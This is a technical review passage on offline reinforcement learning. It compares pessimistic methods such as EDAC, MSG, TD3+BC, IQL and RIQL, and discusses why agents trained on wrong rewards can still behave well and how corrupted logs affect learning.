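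EDAC's average score over 18 locomotion logs was 85.2, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N and 73.7 for CQL, which An and colleagues reran. Its actions were also further from the logged actions than CQL's were. Ensembles take less time to train than their size suggests, because the networks can run in parallel. A thousand training steps took 31 seconds with EDAC, 38 with CQL and 44 with SAC-N using 500 networks.

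Both of these methods train all their networks on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can raise some estimates instead of lowering them. The penalty changes the target for one state and action, and the network generalises that change to others, sometimes with the opposite sign. In 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems, the penalty raised at least one estimate. Their method, MSG, computes each network's target only from that network's own estimates. It applies pessimism afterwards, when it trains the policy on the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

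With 64 networks, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 in the two large ant mazes. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, although their code differed by only two lines. On locomotion logs, taking the minimum of four networks with a shared target did as well as MSG, but increasing the number of networks to 64 lowered this method's scores on seven of twelve logs. This is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' finding that more networks help, and neither paper resolves the difference.

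Training many independent networks takes a lot of compute. MSG with 64 of them trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less compute, but they were unreliable in the mazes. In 2026, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* still described ensemble size as SAC-N's main drawback. Ensembles also struggle when the log contains only expert behaviour, because they have no examples of bad actions from which to learn sensible uncertainty estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a CQL-style penalty for such logs.

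### An imitation penalty on the policy

Fujimoto and Gu wanted the smallest change that would make an ordinary algorithm work offline. Their method, TD3+BC, leaves the critic alone and trains the actor π to maximise

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action. The first term favours actions with high values, and the second pulls the actor back towards the log. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the balance unchanged.

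Suppose the logged action is 0, the Q-values average 100, and the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit of action. Then λ is 0.025, and the actor chooses the action x that maximises 0.5x − x², which is 0.25. If the critic's estimate rose more steeply, the actor would move further from the logged action. The penalty for moving away is the same whether the logged action was good or bad, which limits the method on logs of poor behaviour.

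TD3+BC averaged 65.3 over 15 locomotion logs, compared with 51.0 for Fujimoto and Gu's run of CQL. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. TD3+BC no longer led CQL in Kostrikov and colleagues' later comparison, which used newer logs and a faster implementation of CQL.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL; Kostrikov et al.) never evaluates the critic on unlogged actions during training. It aims to estimate the value of the best logged action in each state without searching for that action. Using the logged next action in every target would be the simplest way to avoid unlogged actions, but it would estimate the value of the behaviour policy, which may be poor.

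They train a second network, V(s), which takes only the state as input. Let u = Q(s, a) − V(s) for a logged action. The loss for V is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Errors therefore get a weight of τ when the action is better than V and 1 − τ when it is worse. With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary regression and V is the average value of the logged actions. With a higher τ, V moves towards the best of them. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

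In the two-action example, 90% of the records have a value of 10 and 10% have a value of 12. With τ = 0.9, the two sides balance when 0.1 × 0.9 × (12 − V) = 0.9 × 0.1 × (V − 10), which gives V = 11. V is 10.2 with τ = 0.5 and 11.8 with τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact fitting, V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. In practice, a very high τ makes training harder, so they used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for the ant mazes.

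The Q-network then trains on the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over the possible next states. Keeping V separate matters when transitions are random, because applying the expectile loss directly to the targets would make an action that once led to a good state by luck look like a good action.

Finally, IQL trains a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which maximises

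exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

over the logged actions. (Here β is a setting and no longer a probability.) This is behaviour cloning with extra weight on actions that are better than V. In the example, β = 1 raises the second action's probability from 10% to 45%, and β = 3 raises it to 98%. IQL thus trusts the value of 12 because the action is in the log, whereas CQL with α = 1 would take it only 19% of the time. If 12 came from a few lucky records, IQL would have little protection.

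Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on nine locomotion logs and six ant mazes. These are average normalised scores, with training times from their own implementations:

| Method | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 | 10 minutes |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 | 20 minutes |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 | 80 minutes |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 20 minutes |

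The three offline methods score almost the same on locomotion, where many of the logs contain near-optimal behaviour. Their scores differ widely on the mazes, which require stitching. MSG averaged 83.6 on the same six mazes, though with settings chosen separately for each maze.

### Why covering one good policy can be enough

The theoretical case for pessimism rests on a short argument. Let J(π) be a policy's true value and Ĵ(π) its estimated value, and suppose that no estimate is too high. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. Then

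J(learned) ≥ Ĵ(learned) ≥ Ĵ(best) = J(best) − (the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the best policy).

The learned policy's true value is at least its estimate, because estimates are never too high, and that estimate is at least the best policy's estimate, because the learner chose the highest one. The learned policy's shortfall is therefore at most the error in the best policy's estimate, which is small if the log covers what the best policy does, however badly it covers everything else. Without pessimism, the learner may choose a policy whose value it overestimates, so the log would have to cover every policy it might choose. The argument also works with any other good policy in place of the best one.

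For example, suppose the best action in a one-step problem appears 400 times in the log with an average reward of 0.6, while another action appears once with a reward of 1. A learner that picks the highest average chooses the second. A pessimistic learner might subtract 1/√n from an average of n records, which leaves 0.55 for the first action and 0 for the second. If no average is off by more than its penalty, the action with the highest penalised value has an expected reward within 0.1 of the best action's, which is twice the best action's penalty.

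*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a bound of this kind for tasks with many steps. With S states, H steps and n logged episodes, the shortfall is of order √(H³SC*/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C* is the single-policy concentrability coefficient. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes. If the log covers the best policy half as well, C* doubles, and it takes twice as many episodes to keep the shortfall the same.

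The bound applies to tables, where the learner can count the records for each state and action. With camera images or joint angles, almost every state is unique, so counts are useless. CQL's penalty and an ensemble's disagreement substitute for the count, but nobody has shown that they are always large enough in a deep network.

### Too much caution, and tuning without trials

Pessimism can hurt more than it helps, depending on the log. In An and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah's log of everything that an expert recorded during training, plain soft actor-critic scored 86.8, ahead of EDAC with 84.6 and CQL with 76.9. The log was broad enough to correct most mistakes, so CQL's extra caution only lowered its score. On Hopper's medium log, though, plain soft actor-critic scored 0.8, while CQL scored 61.9 and EDAC 101.6.

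It is hard to find the right amount of distrust without trial runs, and many published scores rely on tuning in the simulator, which Fu and colleagues objected to. SAC-N uses five or fewer networks on some logs and 500 on another, and MSG's maze scores are the best from several combinations of settings.

Implementation details and hyperparameters also affect performance. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's changes to the network architecture, the actor's early training and other details unrelated to its penalty, performance fell sharply on many tasks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists five changes to IQL that each reduced the total score by 14% to 17%, including a different policy learning rate, a higher τ and unscaled rewards.

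Even a well-tuned policy may be unreliable. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. The gap was usually small for policies trained online but surprisingly large for all the offline methods. Scores also swung between evaluations late in training, so a policy's quality could depend on when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states absent from the training data.

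### Unfamiliar states in deployment

Every method in this section guards against unlogged actions only in logged states. None of them prepares the policy for unfamiliar states in deployment, a gap that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in the CQL paper.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, describe three ways an agent can reach states missing from the dataset. It may take an unlogged action, because no penalty on such actions is perfect. It may start in a new state or reach one by chance after a logged action. Something outside its control, such as wind or a person, may also push it off course. Pessimism about actions can reduce only the first problem.

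To see how often learned policies leave the logged data, researchers trained policies with CQL and TD3+BC on the HalfCheetah medium-expert log. They collected 50,000 states from each policy and plotted them with the log's states on a two-dimensional map. Both policies reached regions that the log did not cover, including some where even an expert could earn very little reward. The map illustrates the problem more than it measures how often it occurs.

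Their own method, SCAS, trains the policy to recover from unlogged states. It adds random noise to a logged state and uses a learned model of the task to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. Training then adjusts the action to bring the predicted state closer to the next state in the log, giving more weight to high-value next states. On the same map, the states SCAS visited stayed almost entirely within the region covered by the log. Mao and colleagues also prove, for idealised versions of this training term, that the best policy takes only logged actions in logged states, so the term discourages unlogged actions too.

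### Is value learning the main bottleneck?

If policies fail mainly in unfamiliar states, better value estimates may not help much. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They first trained a value function with IQL or one of two simpler methods, then trained a policy from it in three different ways. They also varied the amount of data for each step independently, in more than 15,000 runs across eight environments.

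How the policy was trained often mattered more than how the values were learned. Advantage-weighted regression, which IQL uses, did worst in many cases. Training the policy to maximize the critic's values with a behavior-cloning penalty, much as TD3+BC does, matched or beat it in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, the penalty method scored 191 and advantage-weighted regression scored 99, using the same IQL value function. The main exception was a large ant maze with sparse rewards, where learning the values was harder than training the policy.

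Park and colleagues offer three reasons. Weighted cloning can only blend logged actions, while the other actor can move a little beyond them. Its exponential weights can let a few records dominate. For example, a record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Because every weight is positive, a flexible network can memorise all the logged actions, good and bad, and end up close to plain cloning.

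They then let IQL agents continue training online in six tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the error hardly changed on logged states or on similar held-out states. It fell only on the states the agent itself visited, and the error on those states was also the best predictor of performance. The offline policies had apparently already learned most of what they could about familiar states.

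One remedy is broader data. In two tasks, logs from experts with more random noise in their actions generally gave better policies, even though the individual actions were worse. Another is to adjust the policy while it runs, for instance by shifting each action slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This improved on IQL in many tasks. But Park and colleagues point out that it relies on the critic in states where the critic has no data, contrary to the pessimistic approach.

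These results do not make pessimism unnecessary, because all three value methods already avoid unlogged actions in their targets. The experiments instead show what limits performance once overestimation is under control, and this varies by task. In the 2025 tests with up to a billion transitions, longer value targets helped greatly in the giant maze but did not help in the eight-cube task, where giving the policy intermediate goals improved performance.

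By 2026, researchers were still working on both halves. Zhang and colleagues phase out the pessimism in their choice of target actions during training, arguing that a better policy needs less of it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to estimating uncertainty with ensembles. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) takes IQL's value step as background and proposes a new kind of policy. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) studies learning during deployment. None of this work has settled which half matters more in general, and the results on the large maze suggest that long tasks with rare rewards will keep value learning difficult for some time.

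## Agents trained on wrong rewards that still behave well

Pessimism can also make offline agents tolerate wrong rewards, which seems to contradict the fragility described so far. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard logs with a wrong one, and many offline agents still learned to hop, walk or handle objects. Some did better than agents trained on the true rewards. Online agents, by contrast, are usually very sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

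### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues trained agents on three wrong rewards: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Hopper's true reward is 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Reversing the sign therefore penalises the robot for staying up and for moving forward.

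They trained about 16,000 agents on 30 logs. Half the logs came from D4RL and covered Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah at five levels of quality. The other half came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. The five algorithms were CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic actor-critic methods. Among the value functions that roughly fit the log, their critics favour those that give the learned policy a low value. The Decision Transformer predicts actions from recent history and a desired return, and has no explicit pessimism.

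These are ATAC's normalised scores on six of the logs:

| Log | Log's average | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
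| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium log, the agents trained on wrong rewards scored about twice the log's average. They stayed upright for nearly all of each 1,000-step episode, whereas the logged runs lasted 457 steps on average. Cloning did much worse, so imitation alone cannot explain the result.

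ATAC did not tolerate wrong rewards on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, where they halved its score and left it below behaviour cloning. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, agents trained with wrong rewards easily beat the logged behaviour but fell far short of the agent trained with true rewards.

Results with the robot arm were also mixed. ATAC inserted the peg 82% of the time with true rewards and between 83% and 92% with wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning. Under the negated rewards, failed attempts received more total reward than successful ones, because they lasted longer and no step had a negative reward. In drawer opening, however, zero rewards cut ATAC's success rate from 72% to 35%, while cloning succeeded 88% of the time.

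Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each kind of reward, by running trial agents in the simulator and comparing their true scores. The agents with wrong rewards therefore had some indirect help from the true reward. In the Hopper and Walker2d logs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot fell.

Removing the falls affected some scores by itself. ATAC scored 18.8 on Hopper's random log with true rewards but no falls, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from the missing falls. On Walker2d's medium log, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and between 1 and 15 with wrong rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with true rewards and no falls, so its low scores with wrong rewards do not show that it needs correct rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's target network became less stable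 without recorded endings.

### Why staying within the log can be enough

A pessimistic agent assigns low values to unlogged actions. Bootstrapping carries those values back to earlier steps, so the agent also avoids logged actions that lead to states from which the log records no actions. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct.

This helps only if staying within the log means behaving well, as it often does. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer runs usually have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. In a companion summary, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they point out that people collecting data often stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress, which has the same effect.

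Suppose an upright walker has two actions. A steady step keeps it upright, and a lunge tips it over. The log contains 20 long runs of 100 steady steps and 80 short runs of four steady steps followed by a lunge. It has no actions from the tipped position, because recording stopped there. Every reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the learner values any unlogged action at −200, the lowest target value that Li and colleagues allowed for ATAC and PSPI in this setting. The two actions then have these values:

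- The lunge leads to a position with only unlogged actions, so it is worth 0 + 0.99 × (−200) = −198.
- The steady step leads back to the upright position, where the walker can take another steady step, and so on forever. It is worth 0.

The learner always takes the steady step, although the rewards did not differ between the two actions. A cloned policy lunges once every 30 steps on average, because it copies the log's proportions and 80 of the 2,400 records are lunges.

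The walker also learns to stay up when its rewards are negated, if the pessimism is strong enough. If the true reward is 1 per step, the negated reward is −1, and an endless run of steady steps is worth −100. The lunge is worth −1 − 198 = −199, which is lower than −100, so the agent avoids it. If unlogged actions were valued at only −50, the lunge would be worth −50.5, and the agent would learn to fall.

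The example also shows why Li and colleagues removed the falls. If the log included the fall as a normal ending, an agent could fall while staying within the logged data. With negated rewards, falling would end the penalties after two steps, so the lunge would return about −2, much better than walking.

Li and colleagues tested the same idea on a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Of 500 logged episodes, 400 ended in the lava and 100 reached the key and stayed there. An agent that cloned the logged behavior went into the lava. An agent trained with a pessimistic method that stores values in a table found the best route to the key, whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

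An agent can stay up without doing the task. If the walker's log also contained long runs of standing still, the learner could survive by either walking or standing still, and a reward of zero would not favour walking. This seems to have happened on Hopper's medium-replay log. PSPI with negated rewards kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31, about what a hopper would score by standing still.

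### What the log has to contain

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of collecting as much of the logged reward as possible while taking only actions that the log contains for the current state. The logged reward may be wrong, but this constraint depends only on which states and actions the log contains.

The log has a positive data bias of 1/ε if, for every wrong reward in the set under consideration, every policy that solves the constrained problem with that reward has a true return within ε of the best possible return. A policy that only approximately solves the problem may fall slightly further short. If the log also covers what the best policy does, the learned policy's shortfall is at most ε plus terms that shrink with more data and stronger pessimism.

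This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that staying within the log is good enough. It becomes more informative in the cases where Li and colleagues can prove that it holds:

- If the log records only the best policy, the agent can stay within the log only by copying that policy. The bias is then infinite, and any reward will do.
- If every logged action is almost as good as the best action in its state, every policy that stays within the log is nearly optimal. With γ = 0.99, losing at most 0.01 per action costs at most 1 in total, when returns can be as high as 100.
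- If the wrong reward ranks the policies within the log in the same order as the true reward, maximising it leads to the same choice.

An agent trained on wrong rewards may behave badly even if its log contains mostly expert behaviour. If the expert occasionally takes a very bad action, behaviour cloning will rarely copy it. But an agent constrained to actions in the log can still take that action, and a wrong reward may lead the agent to choose it every time.

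The condition also explains the failures in the table. All HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so length cannot separate good runs from bad ones. The medium-expert log contains surviving runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and an agent can tell which to follow only from the reward. The medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies, so they also contain several ways to survive.

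This explanation of the D4RL results is partly inference, because Li and colleagues compared logs with different amounts of length bias but did not shorten or lengthen the runs in one log to see whether the agent's tolerance of wrong rewards changed. Their proofs cover nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI but not CQL, IQL or the Decision Transformer. The proofs also do not account for how hard it is to find a surviving policy with a neural network.

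### When the log matters more than the reward

Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as "doubly robust", because a pessimistic agent can do well if either the rewards are correct or the log has a positive bias. This robustness could be useful where good reward labels are expensive, but it does not protect against someone who deliberately changes the log, since the wrong rewards in these tests did not target a particular weakness.

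The same mechanism can prevent a correct reward from changing behaviour. If every long run in the walker's log showed a limp, a reward for walking evenly would have little effect, because the log would contain no even steps to choose. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents may learn social biases from their data, and that relabelling the rewards cannot easily correct those biases.

More varied data therefore gives the agent better behaviour to choose from, but also makes it more dependent on the reward. With true rewards, ATAC scored 101.5 on Hopper's medium-replay log and 84.8 on the narrower medium log. With negated rewards, it scored only 48.1 on medium-replay, compared with 91.5 on medium.

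People can also restrict what an agent does by choosing which records its log contains. Li and colleagues removed every transition marked as unsafe from 16 logs in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that records a cost for unsafe events. They then trained ATAC on the rest with no explicit safety constraint. ATAC kept its average cost within the limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. But in the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit.

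### Benchmark scores that do not measure the reward

These results are a particular problem for research on learning rewards from human preferences. In a typical study, people compare pairs of recorded segments, a network learns a reward that fits their choices, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on that reward. If a policy trained with zero rewards scores just as well, a good final score is not evidence that the network learned the right reward.

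Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently found this problem in D4RL in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They used advantage-weighted regression, the weighted form of cloning that IQL uses to train its policy. On HalfCheetah's medium log, the agent earned a return of 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,898 with every reward set to zero. In an earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), they explained that algorithms that stay close to expert actions will act like experts regardless of the reward.

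Shin and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of a survival instinct than Li and colleagues'. With zero rewards, their algorithm reduces to plain cloning, so those results cannot show that an agent survives longer than a clone would. Some of the scores that were similar with true and zero rewards also came from agents that failed with both. On HalfCheetah's expert log, the return was 468 with true rewards and 493 with zeros, while D4RL's reference expert gets about 12,000.

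Shin and colleagues also found tasks where the reward clearly mattered. In a medium-sized maze, using a log of a ball moving between random locations, replacing the true rewards with zeros lowered the score from 134.6 to 34.5. In a traffic-merging task, the same change lowered the score from 160.3 to 85.6, below the 117.0 of a random policy. They recommend testing learned rewards on logs of random or multi-task behaviour.

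Most earlier preference studies had relied on D4RL, so Choi, Jung and colleagues built new logs for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The logs cover Meta-World and another set of simulated control tasks, and the researchers tested them with zero, random and negated rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Meta-World logs because agents trained on them with random or constant rewards cannot learn the tasks.

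Li and colleagues had found the opposite in many Meta-World tasks, but they had changed the environment so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded. In the original version, successful and failed episodes both last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say such data generally lack a positive bias. How the end of an episode is recorded may therefore determine whether a benchmark tests the reward at all.

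Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias directly. An algorithm trains separately on zero, random and negated rewards, and the lowest of its three true scores goes into the formula

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score).

If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for Hopper's medium log and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. The estimate is infinite when the lowest score reaches the best possible one. It depends on the algorithm as well as the log, since on Hopper's expert log it is infinite for ATAC but about 1 for CQL, which scored 0.7 with zero rewards. Calculating the estimate also requires trial runs, which an organisation with only a log cannot do.

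For a benchmark with a simulator, a simpler check is to report the score after training with every reward set to zero. This check remains relevant because researchers still use D4RL to test learned rewards. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests its learned rewards partly by training offline policies on D4RL tasks.

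## Random and adversarial errors in a third of the log

Li and colleagues' agents coped with wrong rewards partly because the states and actions in their logs were accurate. Faulty sensors, storage errors and intruders can corrupt states and actions too. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered 30% of the transitions in standard logs, changing one part of each transition at a time, and trained several methods on the result. Some of the best methods on clean logs did no better than behaviour cloning on the altered ones.

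### Four parts of a record, two kinds of error

Yang and colleagues used the medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In the random version of the test, they changed one part of each selected record:

- For states, actions and next states, they shifted every coordinate by a random amount of up to one standard deviation of that coordinate across the log.
- For rewards, they substituted a random number between −30 and 30, because offline agents tend to tolerate smaller errors.

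The log stores most states twice, once as the next state of one record and once as the state of the following record. Yang and colleagues altered these copies independently, so when one copy was false, the other was usually still correct.

For the adversarial version, they first trained an EDAC agent on the clean log. For each selected record, they used gradient descent to find the state, within one standard deviation of the logged state in each coordinate, at which EDAC's critic gave the logged action its lowest value. They altered actions and next states in a similar way, and reversed the sign of rewards.

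These errors are adversarial only in a narrow sense, because they lower one critic's estimates and do not directly target the policy trained later. They can do less harm than random ones. On Walker2d, IQL scored 37.7 with adversarial errors in the states and 27.2 with random ones, and CQL scored 61.8 and 19.4 respectively.

### Which methods cope with which errors

After training, the agents acted in an accurate simulator. These are the scores on HalfCheetah with adversarial errors:

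| False part | Cloning | EDAC | MSG | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 34.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 32.6 |
| Actions | 14.0 | 32.7 | 37.3 | −2.3 | 27.5 |
| Rewards | 35.8 | 40.3 | 47.7 | −1.7 | 42.6 |
| Next states | 35.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.6 | 26.7 |

With false states, the ensemble methods EDAC and MSG learned almost nothing, while IQL and cloning still moved fairly well. With false actions, both ensemble methods beat IQL and cloning. A false action leaves the reward and next state true, so the critic learns from a real outcome paired with a slightly wrong action. A cloned policy, however, learns to copy the false action.

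Random errors in the actions hardly hurt cloning, which scored 36.2. A policy fitted by squared error predicts roughly the average logged action, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Adversarial errors tend to be in the same direction, so they shift the average. If the true action is 0.5 and 30% of the logged actions are too low by 0.6, the average falls to 0.32.

Flipping the sign of 30% of the rewards did surprisingly little damage to most methods. Where the critic averages over similar records, the average reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, which is smaller than the true reward but ranks actions in the same order.

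CQL's failures are partly specific to HalfCheetah. With adversarial errors in the states, it scored 78.0 on Hopper and 61.8 on Walker2d, compared with IQL's 32.8 and 37.7. But IQL did best of these five methods when scores were averaged over all three bodies and four parts, with 43.6 for random errors and 33.1 for adversarial ones. EDAC averaged 23.5 and 21.7, about the same as cloning.

### Why a tenth of the records can be enough

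Yang and colleagues also varied the share of false records on Walker2d. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to errors in states, rewards or next states when 10% of the records were false.

Ensemble methods are pessimistic where their networks disagree, which mainly protects against missing data. A false record may not cause disagreement, because it gives every network a target to fit, just as a true record does.

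Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. If 10% of records are false at random, a chain of ten consecutive Bellman targets has a 35% chance of containing no false record, and a chain of fifty has about a 0.5% chance.

But IQL also bootstraps, so this cannot be the whole explanation. To find what protects it, Yang and colleagues changed one component at a time on Hopper and Walker2d, with errors in 10% of each of the four parts. Weakening or removing the expectile loss lowered the score somewhat. When they kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to maximise the critic's estimate, the score fell to nearly zero, far below cloning.

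The protection therefore comes mostly from the last step, weighted imitation. Suppose the logged commands in similar states are 0.2 and 0.3, but false records have caused the critic to assign the highest value to 1.0. A policy trained to maximise the critic's value moves towards 1.0. IQL only reweights 0.2 and 0.3, so its policy stays between them. Wrong values still matter, because with β = 3, overrating a record by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. But the result is usually a poor choice among logged actions, which is much less dangerous than an untried one.

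### What the theorem promises

Yang and colleagues also bound how much worse IQL's policy becomes when it learns from the corrupted log instead of a clean one. Besides ordinary imitation errors, which typically shrink with more data, the bound contains the corruption term

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of records, and ζ is the total corruption. A false reward or next state adds to ζ in proportion to the error it causes in the Bellman target. False states and actions add to ζ by the logarithm of how much they distort the log's action probabilities, so even large distortions add little.

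M is the upper bound that a coverage assumption places on the concentrability coefficient. The bound must hold for the policy that IQL would imitate given clean data, measured against that data, and for the policy it imitates given corrupted data, measured against the corrupted log.

As the log grows, the corruption term vanishes only if ζ grows more slowly than N. When a fixed 30% of records are false, as in the experiments, ζ grows in proportion to N, so the term does not shrink. The term also makes the bound very loose. Suppose M = 1, γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each false reward shifts its target by 1. With 30% of records false, the term is about 15,500, although no two returns can differ by more than 100. It drops below 100 only when fewer than one record in 80,000 is false. The proof also holds only if IQL has already found the correct state values, which is hard when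 the next states are false.

### False next states and heavy tails

IQL did worst when the next states were corrupted. On Hopper with random errors, it scored 1.3 with corrupted next states, 76.3 with corrupted actions, and 69.7 with corrupted rewards. Behavior cloning, which doesn't use next states, scored 19.5.

IQL computes its targets as r + γV(s′). A false reward can shift the target by only about 30, but shifting every coordinate of s′ can produce a posture that the robot never takes, where the value network has to extrapolate and its error has no fixed limit. Most targets remain reasonable while a few are far off, so their distribution has a heavy tail.

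Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the standardised deviations, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues found that false next states sharply raised the kurtosis of IQL's targets, while false rewards barely changed the shape of their distribution. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower scores.

A squared loss works badly with such targets. Suppose ten records of the same action in similar states have targets of 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 and 110, and the last is false. At an estimate of 10, the false record has a residual of 100 and accounts for 10,000 of the total squared error of 10,006. The average minimizes the squared loss, so the estimate moves to 20.

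The Huber loss of a residual x is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. With δ = 1, its slope never exceeds 1, so a residual of 100 affects the estimate no more than a residual of 1. In the example, the best estimate becomes 10.17. If three of the ten targets were 110 and the rest were 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11, the best estimate would be 10.6, while the average would be 40.

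However, the Huber loss reduces the influence of real outliers as well as false ones. If an action earns 100 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, it is worth 10, but the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives an estimate of about 0.11. Yang and colleagues prove that with a suitable δ, the estimate approaches the right value as the log grows, even when the errors have infinite variance. Their proof requires the errors to average zero, which is not true of adversarial next states because they are all chosen to lower the value.

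### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues combined the Huber loss with two other changes to make robust IQL (RIQL).

The simplest change is to rescale each coordinate of the states and next states to mean zero and standard deviation one. Fujimoto and Gu had found little benefit from this on clean logs, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

RIQL also changes how IQL combines its Q-networks. Standard IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate, which helps against most corruption because their estimates differ more on false records. With false next states, though, repeatedly taking the minimum of heavy-tailed estimates made the values increasingly negative. RIQL trains three or five networks and takes a low quantile instead. If five networks estimate 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the minimum is 4 and the 25% quantile is 7. Records with uncertain values still have less influence on the policy,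 but one extremely low estimate no longer determines the result.

These are the average scores over the three bodies:

| False part | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Most of the improvement is in the last row. When Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, the Huber loss mattered most for errors in rewards and next states, and the quantile for errors in states and actions. Training took only about 6% longer than with IQL.

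Random errors in the states remain the hardest case at this noise level. The policy learns from corrupted states but has to act in true ones, which adds to the usual distribution shift. Larger adversarial errors in the actions can make RIQL fail completely. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of these errors on Walker2d, RIQL scored 7.9, and no other method reached 10.

In ant mazes with 20% of records corrupted and mostly smaller errors, RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL averaged 19.4. Cloning and EDAC scored 0 throughout, so cloning's resistance to corruption helps little in a task it cannot learn.

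The comparison favours RIQL somewhat, because Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of its settings and chose one for each body and type of corruption, while IQL kept the same β and τ throughout. An organisation with a corrupted log may not know which part is false, and it cannot test settings in a simulator. The appendix also describes the effect of δ as the opposite of what the formula implies, which makes its tuning advice hard to follow.

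### Using the records before and after

RIQL treats each record separately, but a false state is easier to notice next to the states just before and after it. The Decision Transformer has this advantage because it predicts actions from recent history. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it scored 54.5 on Walker2d with random errors in the states, nearly twice RIQL's 28.4. But its average across all bodies and all corrupted parts of the records was 46.0, compared with 60.0 for RIQL.

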